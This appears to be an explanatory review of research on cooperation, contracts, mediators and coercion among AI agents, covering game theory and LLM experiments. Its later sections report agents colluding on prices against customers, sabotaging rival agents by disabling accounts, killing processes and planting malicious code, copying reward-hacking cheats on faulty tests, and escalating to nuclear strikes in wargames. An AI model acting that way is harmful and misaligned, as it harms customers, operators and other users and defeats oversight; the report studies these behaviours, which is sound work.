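*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies such contracts for agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and any other agent can veto it. The paper proves that if the agents can observe everything relevant and write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the joint payoff. This guarantee is much stronger than the folk theorem's, but it depends on how the agents negotiate. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, where agents vote on one another's proposals, rejecting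 the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium for everyone. Tewolde and colleagues also cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that side payments don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player can commit to its own payments without the other's consent.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, but cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents eat apples and leave the river dirty. A contract lets the others pay whoever cleans. In another, slow cars block an ambulance that loses 100 for every moment of delay, while each car loses 1. Without payments, any improvement for the ambulance would make some car worse off.

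In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents reached the best joint result at every group size. Ordinary training on contracts did less well in the river game with four or eight agents, probably because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned to act under them. A two-stage method fixed this by first training agents under random contracts, then letting them learn which to propose. In the three more complex games, the two-stage method did at least as well as training all the agents as one team, and much better than training them separately, except in one two-agent game with so much food that there was hardly a dilemma.

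In these experiments, the software changes the rewards directly, so no agent can break a contract. Outside them, a court, a platform or an automatic escrow account has to establish who defected and collect the payment. If this enforcer catches only half of all lone defectors, the transfer in the prisoner's dilemma has to be above 4 instead of 2. Defection is harder to establish when effort is hidden. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that when nobody can observe individual effort and a team shares out exactly what it produces, no sharing rule generally gives everyone enough reason to work. Software agents leave logs, which can prove that an agent ran a check but not that it ran the check carefully.

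### How a proposer can use a contract to extort

In the proof by Christoffersen and colleagues, the proposer keeps the entire gain from cooperation. If Row adds a signing fee of 1.9 to the contract for the prisoner's dilemma, Column gets 1.1 by signing and 1 without a contract. Column therefore signs, and Row gets 4.9.

The offer becomes extortion if Row can make refusal worse. Suppose the two agents have been cooperating and each gets 3 per round. Row then binds itself to defect from then on unless Column signs a contract to pay Row 1.9 per round. Column again gets 1.1 if it signs and 1 if it refuses, but it had 3 before. If Column signs, whoever enforces the contract also enforces the extortion. If Column refuses, the joint payoff falls from 6 to 2.

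Christoffersen and colleagues find a related problem when more than one agent can propose contracts. An agent may use one contract to improve what it gets if it rejects the next, which may leave the outcome short of the best joint payoff. They suggest limiting the size of transfers to keep contracts fair, although a limit may also rule out some efficient agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma it would not, because a contract needs only a transfer from a lone defector and no signing fee.

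### Contracts that destroy payoff

In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) proposes contracts under which defectors destroy some of their own payoff instead of paying anyone. In Fligler's example, two suspects agree that whoever confesses will serve an extra six years in prison. For the payoffs used here, the loss must again exceed 2. The table compares a transfer of 2.5 with a loss of 2.5, with Row's payoff listed first.

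| | No contract | Transfer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −1.5, −1.5 |

The losing contract is simpler in large groups, because nobody has to decide how to divide a defector's payment among the others. Fligler proves that the contract can also stop groups from defecting together in a suitably defined prisoner's dilemma with many players, even if the groups' members can share the proceeds. If the contract takes effect only once everyone has signed, signing is a dominant strategy, because a player that signs gets the benefits of cooperation if all the others sign too and loses nothing if they don't.

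Since nobody receives the payoff forfeited under the losing contract, a proposer can't use the penalty to enrich itself. But a lone defection, even by mistake, leaves a joint payoff of only 2.5, compared with 5 under the transfer. Enforcement may also be weaker, because the victim of a defection has a reason to collect a transfer but gains nothing when the defector's payoff is destroyed. The players would probably have to give a deposit in advance to someone who is bound to destroy it if they defect.

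### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that makes moves for the agents that delegate to it. It announces beforehand what it will do in each case. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If Column doesn't delegate, delegating gives Row the same as defecting, so Row never does worse by delegating than by playing for itself.

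Delegating to a mediator works much like the matching programs in a program equilibrium, except that the agents have to trust the mediator instead of reading each other's code. The mediator enforces the arrangement by controlling the agents' moves, so it needs no payments or later rounds. The arrangement fails if an agent can delegate and still act on its own.

Tewolde and colleagues compared these mechanisms using six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. After each round, repeated games continued with probability 0.8. For contracts and mediators, each model wrote a proposal and the group voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in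 which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, so the differences in results show how well the models found and used the cooperative equilibria. The extra information about earlier partners made reputation less effective, although it should help to expose second-order free riders.

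Contracts produced the highest average, but the results were unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

### Models in repeated dilemmas

Whether repetition deters defection depends on how an agent's partner responds, and models' responses differ widely. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. The prompts stated the number of rounds and labelled the moves with neutral letters. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated across the dilemmas in the study.

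| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2% | 1% | under 3% |

Opus and Gemini retaliated against nearly every defection. A strategy that forgives 5% of defections takes about 20 rounds on average to end a cycle of retaliation, twice the length of these games. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22% of the time) than after its partner cooperated (14%), so a partner could gain by defecting.

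The last round separates models that cooperate for the sake of future rounds from those that cooperate anyway. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of all games up to round nine and never in round ten. Opus still cooperated in most last rounds, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, but acknowledges that the models may not reason backwards from the end. The result may also depend on the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in single-round dilemmas, which pose the same choice as a last round.

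Differences between developers' models don't last. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. In the seven tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran with earlier models, Gemini played ruthlessly and OpenAI's models played trustingly. In one of those tournaments, each game had a 75% chance of ending after every round, well above the 50% at which a grim trigger stops deterring defection. OpenAI's models kept cooperating in hostile conditions and did badly as a result. A firm that replaces its agent with a newer version from the same developer may therefore get very different behaviour.

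In Affonso's comparison, the 16 mostly cheaper models played each other as well as fixed strategies, while the nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only fixed strategies, once per combination. Part of the gap between Opus and GPT-5 Nano could therefore come from the difference in opponents.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

The strategies that deter defection can also hold a cartel together. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard model of this market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.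 Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny using the public listings.

A seller that undercuts such a cartel is defecting against the other sellers, but customers benefit. In an example from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents that cooperate gain at the expense of a resource's operator. Two Gemini agents bid for shares of the resource, and each values the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and get half the resource, for a net payoff of 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each, but their net payoffs rise to 0.9. Their joint payoff rises from 1 to 1.8, and the operator's income falls by the same amount, from 1 to 0.2.

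The agents learned to keep their bids low, but the prompt had pointed out the advantage of doing so and suggested punishing high bids. When the prompt told them to consider only the current round, they played the equilibrium. Yao and colleagues also found that the agents gave less weight to each other's payoffs as the last round approached, and almost none right after a partner left the cooperative level.

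### Sabotage between agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents can't all complete their tasks. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most of this was force as defined in the first section, because the agents attacked without first demanding anything. Three agents spent hours undoing work on a program that could end up in only one language.

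With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, in which all the agents stood down or agreed on another way to settle the matter. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or didn't end at all. More capable models were not always gentler, though, since Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their tasks. This contract had no outside enforcer. It also left room for manipulation, and one agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

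### Defection, coordination failure and imitation

A bad joint result can come from strategic defection or from a coordination failure. An agent defects strategically when it gains by departing from the better course while the others stick to it. In a coordination failure, all the agents would be content with the better course once they had reached it. Two agents that both take the shortcut are in a coordination failure when the payoff deduction for a check is 0.10 and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is 0.20, although their behaviour looks the same. They need mutual assurance in the first case and a penalty or a contract in the second.

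Anthropic reports that when 30 copies of a model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. None of them gained from this coordination failure, and a rule for choosing names would have prevented it. Copies of a model also all defected at the same time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which lowered everyone's payoff. Similar reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation.

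In another Anthropic experiment, which is harder to classify, agents that shared a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, up to 30 per second each. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic treats this as the result of agents all acting alike, and suggests a forum where they could agree on rules. But if sending more requests gets an agent more accepted jobs, each agent has a reason to break those rules, and the forum would need a way to enforce them.

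Agents may also misbehave because they have seen others do so. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

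When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the team's shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, and when it contained only honest work, 4% did. Models differed here too, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats.

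Retaliation can't explain this copying, because a teammate's cheat did the agent no harm. The agents may have learned about their own payoffs, namely that cheating would get their work accepted. The experiments partly support this. When agents were told in a single sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated on their own, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

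But in one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Agents that cared only about acceptance should have stopped copying cheats that weren't approved. The record may have shown them how to pass the test, which only a cheat could do, as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed. Vaid's results can't fully separate these two explanations.

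Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work and none of it was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents got a new problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

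Penalties aimed at the original cheater may do little to stop this kind of spread if the cheater's work stays visible. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were less effective once the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still copying it, compared with 20% when it was unmarked.

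## Coercion within an alliance and enforcement by third parties

A victim that is too weak to punish a stronger agent depends on others to do it. Those others may prefer to stay out, because punishing the agent has downsides for them and mostly helps the victim. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) uses the dispute over Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory with about 56,000 people and a US military base, to study this problem. Donald Trump proposed buying Greenland in 2019, and in 2025 he refused to rule out taking it by force. The United States and Denmark both belong to NATO, and Adl and Williams ask why alliances often deter outside rivals better than they restrain their own strongest member. They set out three games and then have language models play through the crisis.

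### Pressure without enforcement

In the first game, the United States either offers Denmark a partnership or applies pressure, such as tariffs or military signals. At the same time, Denmark decides whether to accept or resist. The US payoff is listed first.

| | Denmark accepts | Denmark resists |
|---|---|---|
| **US offers partnership** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **US applies pressure** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

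Pressure is the dominant strategy for the United States, which gets 3 instead of the 2 from partnership if Denmark accepts, and 0 instead of −1 if Denmark resists. Denmark's best reply to pressure is to accept, so the only equilibrium is pressure and acceptance. There, the United States gets 1 more and Denmark 1 less than in an accepted partnership, so the joint payoff stays at 4. If Denmark resisted the pressure, the joint payoff would fall to 0.

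Denmark could get a payoff of 2 if it could commit to accepting a partnership and resisting pressure, because the United States would then choose between payoffs of 2 and 0. But resisting pressure lowers Denmark's payoff by 1, so the United States may not believe that Denmark would resist.

An outside penalty above 1 would also deter the pressure. But in this game, if the United States offers a partnership whatever happens, Denmark does best to resist, which gives it 3 and lowers the joint payoff to 2. The enforcers would therefore have to protect Denmark only if it accepts a reasonable offer.

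### The critical number of enforcers

In the second game, each of the other allies decides whether to help enforce the rule against coercing a member, for instance through sanctions or public condemnation. Suppose *n* others enforce. An ally that joins them gets

*C* = δ*B* − *K*/(*n* + 1) + βΔ*x*

and an ally that stays out gets

*D* = α*W* − γ(*n*/*N*)*P*.

- δ*B* is what upholding the rule is worth to the ally. *B* is the size of the benefit and δ is how much the ally cares about norms.
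- *K* is the total cost of enforcement, which the enforcers share equally.
- βΔ*x* is what the ally gains from helping a partner resist. Δ*x* is the effect on the partner and β is the weight the ally puts on reciprocity, meaning returning kindness for kindness and hostility for hostility.
- α*W* is the benefit of staying on good terms with the strong member. α is the weight on the ally's own material gain.
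- γ(*n*/*N*)*P* is the shame of staying out, which grows with the share of the *N* allies that enforce. γ is the ally's dislike of unequal outcomes.

Suppose there are 30 allies, and that δ*B* is 2.1, βΔ*x* is 0.4, α*W* is 2, *K* is 6 and γ*P* is 3.

| Others enforcing | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
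| 29 | 2.3 | −0.9 |

An ally prefers to enforce if more than five others do and to stay out if fewer than five do. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which everyone enforces and gets a payoff of 2.3 and one in which nobody does and everyone gets 2. All the allies prefer the first, but none wants to enforce alone.

To find the critical number *n*\* in general, set *C* equal to *D*. Let *m* be *n* + 1, let *E* be δ*B* + βΔ*x*, and let *s* be γ*P*/*N*, the shame that each further enforcer adds. Multiplying both sides by *m* and rearranging gives

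*sm*² + (*E* − α*W* − *s*)*m* − *K* = 0.

With the numbers above, this becomes 0.1*m*² + 0.4*m* − 6 = 0. The positive solution is *m* = 6, so *n*\* is 5. Adl and Williams also give a simpler approximation, but it yields almost 11 for the same numbers, so solving the equation is safer.

The critical number rises with the cost of enforcement and with the benefit of staying quiet. Both are high when the offender is the alliance's strongest member, because it usually carries much of the cost of enforcement and because smaller allies near Russia fear losing its protection. Allies that care more about the rule have a lower critical number, and if they act first, more hesitant allies may join them. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's commitment of 42 billion kroner (about $6 billion) to Arctic defence as an attempt to start this process.

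### Leaving enforcement to others

Enforcement is a public good if every ally benefits from the rule, including those that don't enforce it. Adl and Williams make this argument, but their formula gives the benefit δ*B* only to allies that enforce. If an ally that doesn't enforce also gets the benefit of 2.1 when enough others do, the critical number rises from 5 to 19, because each ally can then benefit without enforcing.

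One remedy is to split the cost equally among all 30 allies, whether or not they take part. The cost then no longer affects an ally's decision, but the critical number falls only from 19 to 16, because the larger deterrent is the 2 an ally would lose by angering the strong member. If the alliance also compensated enforcers for half of that loss, the critical number would fall to 6.

The allies could also penalise those that stay out. If the cost is shared but there is no compensation, a penalty above 1.6 means each ally does best by enforcing, whatever the others do. But somebody has to impose this penalty, and each ally may again prefer to leave that to the others.

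An automatic trigger avoids this by having the allies commit before any coercion occurs. Suppose a treaty binds every signatory to enforce, but takes effect only if all 30 allies sign. Each ally gets 2.3 with the treaty and 2 without it, so each should sign. However, the strong member could block the treaty by offering a single ally slightly more than 0.3 to refuse. If the treaty needed only 20 signatures, signing would still be each ally's best choice, and the strong member would have to win over 11 allies. When the trigger works as intended, the strong member doesn't apply pressure, so the allies never have to enforce the treaty. The risk is that the trigger goes off by mistake and binds them to a damaging conflict that nobody wanted.

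### When the target can act

The third game makes Greenland a player. The United States first chooses whether to coerce, then Denmark chooses whether to resist or yield, and finally Greenland chooses whether to appeal to international bodies or concede. If Denmark has resisted coercion, Greenland appeals when

δ*B* − *K*/(*n* + 1) > −0.5,

where −0.5 is its payoff from conceding. With δ*B* at 2.1 and *K* at 6, Greenland needs at least two supporters, since it would get 0.1 with two and −0.9 with one.

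Adl and Williams then give a condition under which cooperation should win out over coercion:

3β + 4γ > α.

Adl and Williams require that 3β + 4γ > α, where α is the temptation to take more, β is the weight on reciprocity and γ is the weight on dislike of unequal outcomes. If α is 1, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, the left side is 1.7 and the condition holds, although neither β nor γ would be enough alone. Reciprocity matters because victims treat a broken norm as a hostile act and retaliate, which adds to the offender's losses. Adl and Williams don't derive the 3 and the 4. They apply the condition sometimes to the strong player's restraint and sometimes to the others' resistance, so it isn't clear whose weights it refers to.

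### Eight models in six roles

In the simulation, language models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. The eight models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3. In each of five rounds, all six players chose simultaneously from eight actions. Four counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threatening to leave an alliance. The others were offers, concessions and two kinds of appeal. Adl and Williams completed 3,604 games and base their main conclusions on those in English.

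With a neutral prompt, 87% of choices were cooperative and 10.7% were escalatory. Escalation rose to 28.6% under a coercive framing, which presented a US acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility. It was 10.9% when the prompt emphasized international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. All eight models became more aggressive under the coercive framing. On an index that combines escalation with broken commitments and norm violations, the increase ranged from 0.015 for Claude to 0.183 for Kimi.

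These results are weaker evidence about the three games than they appear to be. The rates pool all six roles, so Denmark sending ships to defend Greenland counts the same as the United States sending ships to take it, and more escalation could mean more coercion, more resistance or both. For the same reason, the 87% doesn't refute the first game, which predicts only what the United States and Denmark will do. The simulation also can't test the critical number, because a single model played all of NATO.

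Escalation fell from 22.2% to 16.1% when Adl and Williams cast Russia as a spoiler that benefits from division, although they had expected it to rise. They suggest that an obvious troublemaker made the others more restrained, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

The data also have problems. When a call to a model failed, the software recorded a cooperative offer, which inflates the cooperation rate. At least one such offer appears in 524 games. Of the 3,615 game files (including 11 reruns), 1,160 appear to come from a test program that imitates a model's answers, and 317 of those are in the English sample.

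In 58 of the 3,080 games without failed calls, the United States won concessions without using coercion. Adl and Williams take this as proof that a peaceful route to acquisition exists, but 49 of the 58 games were in Danish or Chinese, and their own check identified no game in either language as real.

### What the inferred weights show

Adl and Williams also worked backwards from each model's choices to the preferences that would best explain them, a method called inverse game theory. They assume that an action is worth

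*u* = αΔ*x*ᵢ + βκΔ*x*ⱼ − γ|Δ*x*ᵢ − Δ*x*ⱼ| − δ*v* − η*l*.

Here Δ*x*ᵢ and Δ*x*ⱼ are the action's effects on the player and on the other side. κ is 1 if the other side last cooperated, −1 if it escalated and 0 otherwise. *v* records whether the action violates a norm, *l* records whether it breaks an earlier commitment, and η is the weight on keeping commitments. The method assumes that a model picks an action about 2.7 times as often as another whose value is 1 lower, and finds the five weights that make the model's actual choices most likely. The table shows the models that escalated least and most in English.

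| Model | α | β | γ | δ | η | 3β + 4γ | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.55 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 4.64 | 2.65 | 12.05 | 8.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.19 | 0.19 | 5.00 | −1.17 | 0.30 | 20.57 | 31.7% |

All eight models satisfy the condition 3β + 4γ > α, Kimi by the widest margin. Adl and Williams conclude that the condition is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. No model failed it, however, so the data can't show that it is necessary. The weights on norms and commitments seem to explain more of the difference between Claude and Kimi than the condition does.

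The estimated sizes of the weights are unreliable. When Adl and Williams generated artificial choices from known weights, the average error in the estimates ranged from 56% of a weight's possible range for δ to 106% for η. Kimi's γ of 5.00 is the highest value the method allowed. Adl and Williams therefore rely mainly on the order in which the weights rank the models.

As Adl and Williams say, even accurate weights would describe a model in a particular role, with a particular prompt and a list of payoffs that the researchers chose. A model that plays the United States may be predicting what the American government would do, which may differ from what the model would do as an adviser or as an agent with real tools. The effect of framing is also evidence against treating the weights as fixed preferences, since the same eight actions led to nearly three times as much escalation when they were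 described differently.

Models' decisions were also inconsistent in other experiments. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine made the decision when it was a move in an academic game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. Inferred weights would be more convincing if they predicted a model's choices in a different setting. Adl and Williams plan to test this on a separate set of foreign-policy decisions.

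Until then, the simulation is better evidence that framing can change a model's behaviour than evidence of how the model would behave in use. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that wargames in general are useful for exposing failures in AI agents, but that none should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit.

### Threats in Payne's nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), all five models escalated, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives a more detailed record of threats. It covers 21 games between two rival nuclear powers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of different models met six times, and each model played itself once.

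On every turn, both sides announced their intended action and could add a conditional threat. Each also privately chose an actual action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Once an action reached the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15% chance that an accident would push it one to three steps higher, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

The models made 285 conditional threats. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held firm or escalated after the rest. Payne doesn't compare this rate with turns on which nobody made a threat, so it doesn't measure how well threats work.

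Payne doesn't count how many threats the models carried out. The closest measure is how often a model's action matched what it had announced on the same turn.

| Model | Matched | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to back them up. Claude made 34 and was more likely to go beyond what it had announced. Opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's, a much smaller gap than expected if credibility mattered as much as theory predicts. However, Claude made so few threats that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

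At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a lesser strike or warning by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

The rules encouraged this behaviour. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Territory was zero-sum and the score didn't count the dead, so the scoring can't distinguish taking from destroying. A model playing to win had little reason to concede, and the prompts often included warnings that backing down would be disastrous.

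### What can be compared

The description of the situation had a large effect in both simulations. A deadline made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, as the coercive framing did to the models in the Greenland games. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but with one it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Both simulations also found large differences between models, but the results for Claude models were not consistent across the two. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least aggressive model in the Greenland games, while Claude Sonnet 4 threatened all-out nuclear attack more often than either of its rivals in Payne's game. These are different Claude models, and only Payne's game rewarded escalation with victory.

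The headline figures also measure different things. Payne's 95% is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, while the 10.7% in the Greenland study is the share of choices that escalated, which could mean as little as an angry speech. Each Greenland game has 30 choices, so if the choices were independent, about 97% of games would contain some escalation even at the baseline rate.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers with AI players. They expected escalation because of the results from Rivera and colleagues and from Payne. At first the players avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. A tendency to escalate may therefore depend as much on the rules and the prompt as on the model.

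None of these simulations tested whether more enforcers would deter a coercer. Adding players doesn't necessarily help. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), adding a third agent raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, but that agent was another possible combatant, and there was no agreement to punish whoever attacked first.
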